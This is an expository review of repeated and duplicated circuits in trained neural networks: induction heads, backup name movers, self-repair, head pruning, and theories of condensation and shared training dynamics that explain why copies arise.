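# Repeated and Duplicated Circuits in Trained Neural Networks and Their Origins

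## Repeated parts found in trained networks

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how its parts respond to an input. After training, it often contains copies, meaning two or more parts that do the same job, whatever their origin. A copy can be a single part or a whole circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Most of what researchers know about copies comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from selected earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block called an MLP. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to one running vector per token, the residual stream, which is finally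 converted into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because they all add to the same stream, heads in different layers can perform the same function. Researchers can ablate a head (replace its output with zero or some other value) and measure how the logits change.

Researchers usually look for repeated parts in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough to examine one at a time. Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 4.11 is the last head of the fifth layer.

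### Induction heads and duplicate-token heads

When a text contains the pair A B and later reaches A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the model's score for B as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They defined induction heads only by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens, which a model can't predict from ordinary knowledge of language. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Two heads that pass this test are copies in function, but the test doesn't show whether their weights are similar.

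Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, in models of every size with at least two layers. One-layer models can't form them because an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token's predecessor to the residual stream. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, measured as how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In large models, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning was mostly correlational.

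How many copies a model holds depends on how one counts them. In GPT-2 Small, the behavioural test identifies five induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, froze those five at their average output and gave the model blocks of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. The benefit from the repetition fell by 60.8%. Wang also grouped all the heads using only the weights, by how well the directions one head writes align with the directions another reads. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Freezing the whole group removed 94.7% of the copying, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

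Removing any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect, and Wang considers them redundant. This may overcount the redundant heads, because grouping heads by their connections also includes those that feed the induction heads, and losing one of those stops the copying even if it duplicates nothing. The connections are also uneven, with one previous-token head, 4.11, ranking as the top source for the matching step of all five induction heads.

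Newer open models also contain several induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B by a measure of deviation that uses no definition of induction. Four induction heads, in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22, rank in the top fifteen. The strongest is nearly inactive on generic text, where it ranks 203rd of 208 on a second measure.

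*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed every induction head it identified in each model at once. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so either other parts of the larger model do some of the same work or the search missed a few induction heads.

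GPT-2 Small also has a cluster of three simpler heads in its first layer, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10. All three can be called duplicate-token heads because they attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, but they are not exact copies of one another. Head 0.5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier occurrences, while 0.1 and 0.10 favour nearby ones. Head 0.10 puts only about a quarter of its attention on repeats.

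### The indirect-object circuit

The most complete inventory of repeated attention heads covers only one type of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct one, and the intact model averaged 3.56. Working backwards from the output, they traced the model's choice of name to 26 heads in seven classes, each with at least two heads.

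The last two columns below come from knockouts inside the isolated circuit, with all other heads held at their averages.

| Class | Job | Heads | Score with one head of the class left (most effective measured) | Score with none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records each token's predecessor | 2 | 2.28 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | Marks a name as already seen | 3 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| Induction | Marks the same thing by the induction route | 4 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
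| S-inhibition | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name to the output | 3 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | Pushes that name's score down | 2 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name once the name movers are gone | 8 | – | – |

With all 26 heads in place, the isolated circuit reaches 87% of the full model's score. In the first four rows, keeping only one head from a group scores better than keeping none but clearly worse than the full circuit, so the heads in each group share the work. They contribute unequally, since the circuit scores 1.90 when head 0.1 is the only duplicate-token head and 1.05 when head 3.0 is.

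The name movers behave differently. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three in the full model to check that they had missed no copies, and the score fell by only 5% because other heads in the last three layers took over the copying. The researchers counted eight of these backups, but the number depends on a 2% cut-off in effect size. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the repeated name and makes the model less likely to output it.

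The list of 26 heads is also incomplete. A greedy search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the scores of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original score. Heads outside the 26 must account for some of that gap.

### Why single ablations undercount copies

Researchers usually look for important parts by ablating them one by one. Suppose that heads a and b do the same job and either is enough. Removing a costs nothing because b remains, and removing b costs nothing because a remains. Removing both costs everything. Writing δ(M) for the damage from removing a set M, the part that single ablations miss is the interaction

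I(a, b) = δ({a, b}) − δ({a}) − δ({b}).

For larger sets, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write the total damage as a sum of such terms over every subset. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a head that does nothing on every measurement of single parts in the intact model.

In their set-up for the indirect-object circuit, the intact score is 2.57. Removing the three name movers together lowers the score by 0.28. Removing the three name movers and eight backups one at a time lowers it by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. The difference, nearly half of the joint drop, comes from interaction between the heads.

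Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone puts none of the eight backup heads in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues instead rank heads by how much each one's effect grows once the name movers are removed, which puts about six of the eight in the top twenty. This method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove. It also works on induction circuits in eight other models, where adding the heads it selects to an incomplete circuit always works better than adding random heads. Each model's own next-ranked induction heads also contribute, which is further evidence of surplus copies.

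### Self-repair

Backup name movers are one case of self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their outputs after an ablation, so the network's final output changes less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts.

The researchers first ran each prompt unchanged and recorded every layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured all the later layers again. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the lost direct effect, although it should have fallen by at least that much because later layers also lost an input. One later attention layer typically contributed more to the logit, and late MLPs, which normally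 lower it, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

An attention layer that starts to supply the missing information counts as a candidate copy, but an MLP that stops subtracting does not, because it never performed the ablated layer's function. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP cancels 0.7 of it, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced the head. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the Chinchilla response came from MLPs subtracting less.

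Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, the practice of randomly switching parts off during training, caused the backups they found. The experiment counted against this explanation, because the Chinchilla model had backups even though it was trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work removed whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. Across several model families, many late heads show some repair, but it is partial and very noisy. Repair of the same head may be almost zero on one token and so large on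 the next that removing the head improves the prediction.

Some of the repair comes from a mere rescaling. Before the final step the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller S′ and everything that remains gets louder:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Say the correct logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's lost contribution is 0.5. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit drops by only 0.21 with no substitute head anywhere. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, and they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another portion comes from small sets of neurons that stop cancelling the head's output, as in the Chinchilla MLPs. The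 neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors fixed, the indirect-object backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, so most of that growth does not depend on changes in scaling. Rushing and Nanda note that on broader text some of these heads move names even when the regular name movers are intact, so "backup" describes their role in one type of sentence. By contrast, they observed informally that induction and previous-token heads do not seem to get repaired. That would fit copies that all work at once, because removing one takes away its share and the others were already active.

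The danger of mistaking cancellation for copying may be greater in current open models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer partly reverses the one before it, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is around −0.2, while unrelated layers would give about zero. The next layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer would therefore also remove the next layer's correction, which looks like repair. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so findings about its backups may not transfer directly to these models.

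There is some sign of real substitutes in these models too. *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* reports an informal test on Llama-3-8B, using a prompt that listed pairs of numbers following the rule y = 2x + 3. Switching off every head in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the answer, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. Switching off layer 13 made heads in layer 15 active, and the model still answered correctly when those were switched off. The test covered one rule in one prompt format, so it establishes little about how common such chains of substitutes are.

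### Head pruning

Earlier pruning experiments suggested that trained models have surplus attention heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large percentage of heads from trained models without a significant loss in performance. Some layers worked with a single head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a learnable gate on each head of a translation model's encoder and penalised open gates. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of 48 heads lowered BLEU, a translation score out of 100, by 0.15. Heads with specialised roles were pruned last.

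Recent work suggests that such totals are not counts of copies. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, and the model got slightly better at predicting the text in the WikiText-103 benchmark (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.92). But Chowdhury had used the same benchmark to choose which heads to remove, and the pruned model reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised sequences from its training data. At least some of the removed heads therefore had a function that the benchmark didn't measure.

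Other removable heads are close to idle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of the redundancy in the upper layers of open models to heads that put surplus attention on the start-of-text token, and gives a head in Gemma-3-4B as an example. Removing an idle head does no harm, even though the head does not duplicate another.

Other heads have no replacement. In the mathematics tests of *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), deleting a single head often improved results, but deleting head 3 of the first layer brought performance close to zero. The number of heads that can be pruned thus includes copies, idle heads, and heads whose work the test doesn't measure. It is a better measure of how much a model can lose on a given task than of how often the model repeats itself.

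### Redundancy and width

*Frivolous Units* (2019; published at AAAI 2021) distinguishes prunable units from redundant ones in image classifiers. A unit is prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if a linear combination of other units can reproduce its activity. Only redundant units resemble copies, and even they may match a combination of several units rather than any single one.

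As layers get wider, prunable and redundant units multiply faster than the rest. The remaining units also increase, and a network that starts with few surplus units can gain more useful units than surplus ones. The same growth occurs in networks that memorise randomly labelled images, where doubling the width more than doubles the number of redundant units. This redundancy evidently does not require any real pattern in the data. The balance between prunable and redundant units varies with the initial weights, and depth has no consistent relation to the number of either.

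Vision networks contain distinct repeated units, such as families of detectors that differ only by rotation. Much of their redundancy, however, is spread across a layer without identifiable copies, so that almost any small subset of neurons carries most of the same information. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compares random subsets of a layer's neurons with the whole layer, using a similarity index (CKA) that is high when two sets of neurons treat the same images as alike. In a ResNet50 image classifier trained to resist adversarial images, a random 10% of the neurons scored above 90% similarity to the full layer. The same network with ordinary training had much less of this redundancy, and how well a subset worked on a new task depended on the task.

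## The case for shared training dynamics

Some of the copies described above are in the same layer, such as the three duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 Small. Before training, the parts of a layer are interchangeable, because they read the same input, add to the same output and have the same structure. On the view that copies come from shared training dynamics, this largely explains them. All the parts learn from the same error by the same rule, and that rule often has fewer stable end states than the layer has parts, so several parts can end up alike.

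### Why identical neurons stay identical

The simplest example is a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x).

Neuron k combines the input x with its input weights wₖ, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ, multiplies the result by its output weight aₖ, and adds it to the output. Renumbering the neurons only reorders this sum, so the output stays the same, a property called permutation symmetry.

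Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i of n. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the steps are very small, neuron k follows

daₖ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ σ(wₖ · xᵢ)

dwₖ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ aₖ σ′(wₖ · xᵢ) xᵢ.

The other neurons affect these equations only through the errors eᵢ, which are the same for the whole layer. Two neurons with equal weights therefore receive equal updates and stay equal. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves this for feed-forward networks of any depth and any learning rate. The proof also covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. In a layer of 100 neurons, the result applies to any of the 4,950 possible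 pairs.

Training starts from random weights, so no two neurons are exactly equal at first, and duplicates must become similar during training. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives a counting argument for how this could happen. All the neurons in a layer obey the same equation, so they have the same stable points, where a neuron stops changing and to which it returns after a small disturbance. If there are fewer stable points than neurons and every neuron settles at one, some must settle at the same one. This argument is weakened by the fact that the equation changes during training as the errors change, and Xu, Zhang and Zhou can work out the details only in special cases.

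Random batches can also pull neurons together. Two neurons in a layer see the same batch, so the closer their weights are, the more similar the noise in their updates. In a one-dimensional approximation, Chen, Kunin and colleagues describe a small difference z between two neurons by

dz = μz dt + ζz dB,

where μ is the rate at which the loss alone would drive the neurons apart, ζ is the strength of the batch noise and B is a random walk. The logarithm of z then drifts at a rate of μ − ζ²/2. With μ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.6 the drift is −0.08, so the neurons merge even though the loss favours separating them. Higher learning rates and smaller batches increase the noise, and so should produce more copies. Chen, Kunin and colleagues did find redundant neurons in trained deep networks, along with neurons whose weights had shrunk to nothing.

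### Condensation

Neurons can be copies without having identical weights. The common activation function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so scaling the input by a positive number α scales the output by α. For two neurons whose input weights point the same way,

a₁ ReLU(αw · x) + a₂ ReLU(w · x) = (αa₁ + a₂) ReLU(w · x).

If α = 2, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the pair is exactly equivalent to one neuron with output weight 7. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the merger is only approximate.

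In condensation, a layer's neurons gather into a few groups during training. Xu, Zhang and Zhou give an example with 100 ReLU neurons that learn a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The neurons soon gather in a few directions, and the number of directions then increases as the network fits the curve more closely. A few neurons never move, because they output zero on every training example and so receive no gradient.

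Small initial weights matter because they give the neurons time to turn before the errors change. At first the network outputs almost nothing, so each error eᵢ is close to −yᵢ and stays there for a while. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z. Writing u for the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples, the equations of motion reduce to

daₖ/dt = u · wₖ and dwₖ/dt = aₖu.

Every change in wₖ is now along u. The component in that direction grows exponentially, while the rest keeps its initial size. If the weights start at about 0.001, by the time they reach 0.1 the rest is about a hundredth as large as the component along u. Depending on its initial weights, a neuron ends up pointing along u or directly against it. Both groups affect the output in the same way, because the neurons pointing against u also acquire negative output weights, and with tanh the two minus signs cancel.

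Other activation functions allow more directions. Experiments reviewed by Xu, Zhang and Zhou suggest an upper limit of 2p, where p is the lowest order at which the activation function σ has a nonzero derivative at the origin. This gives two directions for tanh and four for x·tanh(x). With ReLU and extremely small initial weights, the neurons also align with a limited set of directions before the loss starts to fall.

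The argument is harder to make with a third layer. Chen and Luo (2024), in *On the Dynamics of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derive the corresponding equations for small initial weights. In these equations the weights grow to infinity in a finite time, rather than exponentially as in the two-layer equations above, so the approximation eventually fails. Chen and Luo still prove that the neurons condense, but only under an extra assumption, which they support with experiments, about the final stage of growth.

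How small the initial weights must be depends on the width of the layer. The phase diagram described by Xu, Zhang and Zhou covers very wide two-layer ReLU networks with output (1/α) Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x). The initial output weights have standard deviation β₁ and the initial input weights β₂. Two exponents describe how these scales change as the width m grows:

γ = −log(β₁β₂/α) / log m and γ′ = −log(β₁/β₂) / log m.

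A larger γ means a smaller initial output, and a larger γ′ means smaller output weights relative to the input weights. If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the input weights change by much more than their initial size, and the neurons condense. If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the input weights change very little relative to their initial size. The network can still fit the data by combining many tiny changes, but its neurons keep their random directions and do not become copies.

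Suppose α = 1 and all weights start with the same standard deviation, m⁻ˢ. Then γ = 2s and γ′ = 0, so the boundary is at s = 1/2. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is a standard deviation of 0.01. The usual initialisation schemes in PyTorch have an exponent of 1/2, which does not place a network well inside the condensing region. Smaller initial weights would, but they also slow the start of training.

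Networks trained in ordinary ways show some condensation. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, Xu, Zhang and Zhou find clear groups in the last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in the first. They describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress, and don't expect every network to collapse into a few groups.

### Condensation from larger initial weights

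Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches neurons off, can produce condensation without small initial weights. In experiments with 1,000 tanh neurons per hidden layer, dropout produced groups of similar neurons from initial weights of ordinary size, and the network learned faster than one with small initial weights. Xu, Zhang and Zhou suggest that neurons become similar because those still switched on must make up for the missing ones. Dropout is weak evidence for shared dynamics, however, because it also makes spare copies useful. It also can't be the only cause of backups, since the Chinchilla model had them without it.

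The other technique is weight decay, which penalises large weights and so steadily shrinks them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, study two-layer ReLU networks whose initial weights are too large for condensation according to the phase diagram. Their main experiment has 200 neurons and four training points, each with a single number as input. A neuron then has one input weight and one bias (a constant added to its input), which together form an arrow of length rₖ and angle θₖ. The angle follows

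dθₖ/dt = −2 (aₖ/rₖ) q′(θₖ), with q(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ ReLU(xᵢ cos θ + sin θ).

The function q is the same for every neuron. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards its minima, and those with negative output weights turn towards its maxima. With n training points, q has at most 4n minima and maxima in all, or 16 in this experiment. If all 200 neurons settled at these angles, at least 13 of them would share the same angle.

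Weight decay doesn't appear in the equation for the angle, since shrinking an arrow leaves its direction unchanged. Instead, it causes condensation by keeping the error from vanishing, in three stages:

1. The network fits the data quickly, with the loss reaching its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The neurons still point in many directions. A small error remains, close to e = −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, I is the identity matrix and K measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.
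2. The neurons shrink until about epoch 16,000. Early in this stage K falls roughly as e^(−2λτ) over a time τ, so the remaining error grows by the inverse factor. This makes the minima of q deeper and their pull on the neurons stronger.
3. With the sizes of the neurons nearly constant, the angles within each group converge exponentially. By epoch 80,000 the neurons form two tight groups.

The proof for the third stage assumes that a group is already near a slowly moving minimum and that each neuron's input and output weights are equal in size. With other target curves, the networks settled on more directions than the target needed, so the number of groups need not match the number of parts in the task. Xu, Lin and colleagues also observed weight decay aligning the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, in a small transformer, but they leave the theory for transformers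 open.

### The embedding principle

A wide network whose neurons have condensed behaves like a narrower one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, show that such solutions exist in every wider network of the same depth. Take a neuron in the narrow network with input weights w and output weight a. Replace it with two neurons that both have input weights w, and give them output weights αa and (1 − α)a, where α can be any number. Their contributions add up to the original one:

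αa σ(w · x) + (1 − α)a σ(w · x) = a σ(w · x).

Suppose the narrow network was at a critical point, where every gradient is zero and training stops. In the two-layer example, this means that

Σᵢ eᵢ σ(w · xᵢ) = 0 and a Σᵢ eᵢ σ′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

Splitting the neuron leaves the errors unchanged. The gradient for each new output weight is proportional to the first sum, so it is still zero. The gradients for the two sets of input weights are proportional to the second expression multiplied by α or 1 − α, so they are zero too. The wider network is therefore also at a critical point, and since α can take any value, there is a line of such points. The general proof covers fully connected networks with any number of layers, any training data and any differentiable loss.

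Training does pass near these points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 500-neuron tanh network. When training first stalled, the network's output was nearly the same as that of the best one-neuron network, and by the end it was close to that of the best three-neuron network. They also trained 400 ReLU neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits from small initial weights. When the loss stalled, the neurons whose weights had grown noticeably formed 58 groups, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9 within each group. The researchers replaced each group with one neuron and continued training the smaller network until it stalled at the same loss. The two networks gave the same answer on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images.

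These groups came from a pause in training, so they may not last until the end. Critical points include minima, where no small change reduces the loss, and saddles, where some small changes do. Splitting a neuron can turn a minimum into a saddle. In one test, a minimum of a two-neuron network gained one direction of descent when embedded in a three-neuron network, and two when embedded in a four-neuron network. Copies at such a saddle can separate as training continues. They are more likely to last if separating them would not reduce the loss.

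A similar result holds for attention. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) constructs parameter settings of a larger multi-head network that reproduce a smaller one, including some in which several heads implement the same function.

### Attention heads that begin as copies

The heads of an attention layer have the same permutation symmetry as neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) expresses the layer's output as a sum with one term per head, so reordering the heads doesn't change the output. This symmetry doesn't establish whether heads become copies of each other during training or take on different functions from the start.

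*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) tested this with an artificial language. Each token depends on the previous 12 positions, divided into three groups of four, and the first group has the most influence. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group. At the start of training, the heads spread their attention evenly. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the first group, so they had become copies of one another even though the best solution has no copies. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own.

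To explain this, Yüksel and colleagues analyse a simpler regression task with the same structure. Head k has attention weights sₖ, which determine how much it reads from each position, and a value matrix Vₖ, which determines what it does with the information. G is the target and P is the combined output of all the heads, both expressed in terms of what each position contributes:

dVₖ/dt = (G − P) sₖ

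dsₖ/dt = Π(sₖ)² Vₖᵀ (G − P), where Π(s) = diag(s) − ssᵀ.

As with neurons, the remaining error G − P is the same for every head. If h heads start out equal and already lean at least slightly towards the most important position, they all converge on it:

sₖ → s₁* and Vₖ → (m₁/h) V₁*.

Here s₁* puts all the attention on that position, V₁* is the correct way to process it, and m₁ is the strength of its contribution. Each head ends up contributing 1/h of the same computation.

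Heads that start nearly equal follow almost the same path for a while. If each differs from the common starting point by at most ε, the difference stays below ε·e^(ct) up to time log(1/ε)/(2c), where c depends on the task. At that time the bound is √ε, so a difference of 0.0001 can grow to at most 0.01. When Yüksel and colleagues made the heads exactly equal, the network learned the first pattern and then stopped improving, because nothing could separate the heads.

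Normally, a small difference between the heads eventually lets one of them switch away from the first task, and which one depends on the details of the starting weights. While that head still reads partly from the first position, its new value matrix adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads' value matrices shift in the opposite direction, which cancels this term. The other heads also take over the switching head's share of the first task. With three heads, each remaining head's share rises from a third to a half, and when the next head switches, the last one performs the whole task.

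The equations also explain why the other heads stay. Once a head puts all its attention on one position, Π(sₖ) is zero and its attention weights stop changing. The theorems assume as many heads as patterns. If the same process also took place with more heads than patterns, the surplus heads should remain as copies on the most important pattern and contribute equally. With ten heads and three patterns, for example, two heads would leave that pattern and eight would remain. In GPT-2 Small, heads of the same class contribute unequally, so the prediction of equal contributions is at best an approximation there.

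### Why surplus heads stay redundant

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates how long this common phase lasts in a different task. The model receives L tokens, each a list of D numbers, and has to return the one that contains a signal. The others are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions k*_f, with weights θ_f that vary between sequences. Each head h has one vector, k_h, and gives more attention to tokens that align with it. The model averages the outputs of its H heads.

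When D is large, a few numbers are enough to describe the training:

m_hf = k_h · k*_f, which measures how closely head h aligns with direction f, and r, which describes the parts of the heads' vectors outside all of these directions.

They follow the gradient of the expected error E:

dm/dτ = −∂E/∂m and dr/dτ = −∂E/∂r.

Suppose the signal always contains the same amount of one direction, while a second direction appears with a random sign. All the heads first align with the constant direction, which is the average signal. This takes a time that does not depend on D. At the end of this phase every head has

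m_h = x·𝔼[θ] + O(D^(−1/2)),

where 𝔼[θ] is the average of the signal weights and x is the same for all heads. If the average signal is zero, this first phase does not occur.

The heads separate much later, after a time of order log D. Two random vectors in D dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√D, so at first the heads barely differ along the second direction. Their alignment with that direction then grows exponentially, roughly as e^(cτ)/√D for some growth rate c, and becomes large when τ ≈ log D/(2c). In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, the first phase took about 1 unit of time and the separation took about 10. Raising D to 100 million would only double log D.

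The heads separate because a signal with a random sign requires different heads for each sign. For a direction that is zero on average, the change in error near the start is approximately

ΔE ≈ A(Σ_h m_h)² − B Σ_h m_h²,

with A and B positive. If two heads both move by 0.1, this gives 0.04A − 0.02B. If they move by 0.1 in opposite directions, the first term disappears and the error changes by −0.02B. Splitting the heads is therefore always better than moving them together. Directions with a larger variance separate the heads sooner, so specialisation happens in steps.

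If there are more heads than useful roles, some remain redundant. With two directions, for example, ordinary softmax heads learn the four combinations of plus and minus signs, so eight heads cannot all be different. Heads with equal alignments also receive equal average gradients, so only differences in the initial weights or the training batches can separate them. A head also can't switch off, because softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, makes the weights add up to 1. The head therefore still produces an output when it has no useful input.

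In this model, surplus heads do harm by adding noise to the average. Output weights can reduce a head's contribution across all inputs but can't adjust it for each input. Sagitova and colleagues reduced the error with two other versions of softmax that let individual heads contribute almost nothing. Their result is among the best evidence for shared dynamics, because training leaves redundant heads in place even where they make predictions worse. In other solvable models, which learn a regression from examples in the prompt, redundant heads are nearly harmless. Heads that start on the wrong side of a split can also move to the other side later, so not every early arrangement is permanent.

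### How far the argument reaches

The main objection is that nearly all of these results come from small models, and many of the proofs require tiny or nearly equal initial weights. In the theorem of Yüksel and colleagues, the common phase it guarantees shrinks to nothing as ε approaches 1. Their experiments go further than the theorem. The same sequence appeared with different initial scales, optimisers and dataset sizes, but only on variants of one artificial task.

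Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, connect the theory to real text. They analyse a one-layer transformer with small initial weights. Its token embeddings (the vectors representing tokens) and output weights first condense onto a single direction, while the attention weights hardly change. Attention then grows and focuses on frequent tokens, and this focus later weakens as the embeddings adapt. If the rarer tokens were all exactly equivalent, no new direction could emerge at that point and learning would stall, but small differences between them open a new direction and the cycle starts again. The researchers found the same stages in experiments on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple children's stories). This is evidence that condensation happens on natural language, although it concerns directions inside the weight matrices more than separate heads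 doing the same job.

Permutation symmetry also doesn't guarantee a common phase. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes linear attention, which has no softmax, as learning one head at a time while the weights of the others stay near zero, so the unused heads don't become copies. The difference from softmax attention probably arises in the first updates. A softmax head with tiny weights still attends evenly to every position, so all the value matrices immediately receive nearly the same update. A linear head with tiny weights attends to almost nothing, so its growth depends on how large its weights already are, and a small initial difference in size can decide which head learns first. A simplified version of Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, removes this one-at-a-time pattern, so the optimiser matters too.

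The theory is incomplete for larger transformers. Many of the analyses above describe training as a series of pauses near saddles, each followed by a step to a more complex solution. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists it as an open problem to prove that this description holds throughout training, especially in deeper networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the link between these pauses and head specialisation has not yet been fully established in realistic transformers.

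Copies at different depths are the hardest case for this explanation. Exchanging a head in layer 4 with one in layer 15 generally changes what the network computes, because the layers in between alter the residual stream that the later head reads. A head's gradient depends on its input and on the error signal from later layers, and both differ with depth. Two heads in different layers could therefore start with identical weights and diverge at the first update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the embedding principle can connect networks of different depths.

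A weaker version of the argument might still apply to neighbouring layers. If each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, heads in adjacent layers read similar inputs and receive similar error signals, so training could push them in similar directions. None of the proofs above establishes this, and it is less plausible for heads many layers apart, as some of Gemma-2-2B's induction heads are.

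## The case for separate discovery

Copies in distant layers are hard to explain by shared training dynamics, but they are less puzzling if each part of the network can reach the same solution on its own. Most of the evidence for this view comes from comparing whole networks. Two networks trained separately from different initial weights share no weights or error signal, so neither can influence the other. If both still develop the same detector or circuit, the data and the task must be enough to produce it twice, and perhaps they can do so twice within one network.

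### From convergent learning to universality

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. All four used the 2012 AlexNet design, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. The researchers paired neurons from different networks by how strongly their activity correlated over the same images.

Some neurons in one network had almost perfect counterparts in another, but many had none. In the first convolutional layer, 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

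A neuron with no single counterpart in another network may still do something that several neurons there do together. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer neuron in one network from an average of 4.7 neurons in another, and a second-layer neuron from 2.5. The networks had learned similar groups of patterns but divided them differently among their neurons. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces and another five. So the data may determine what a network learns without determining how many neurons it uses.

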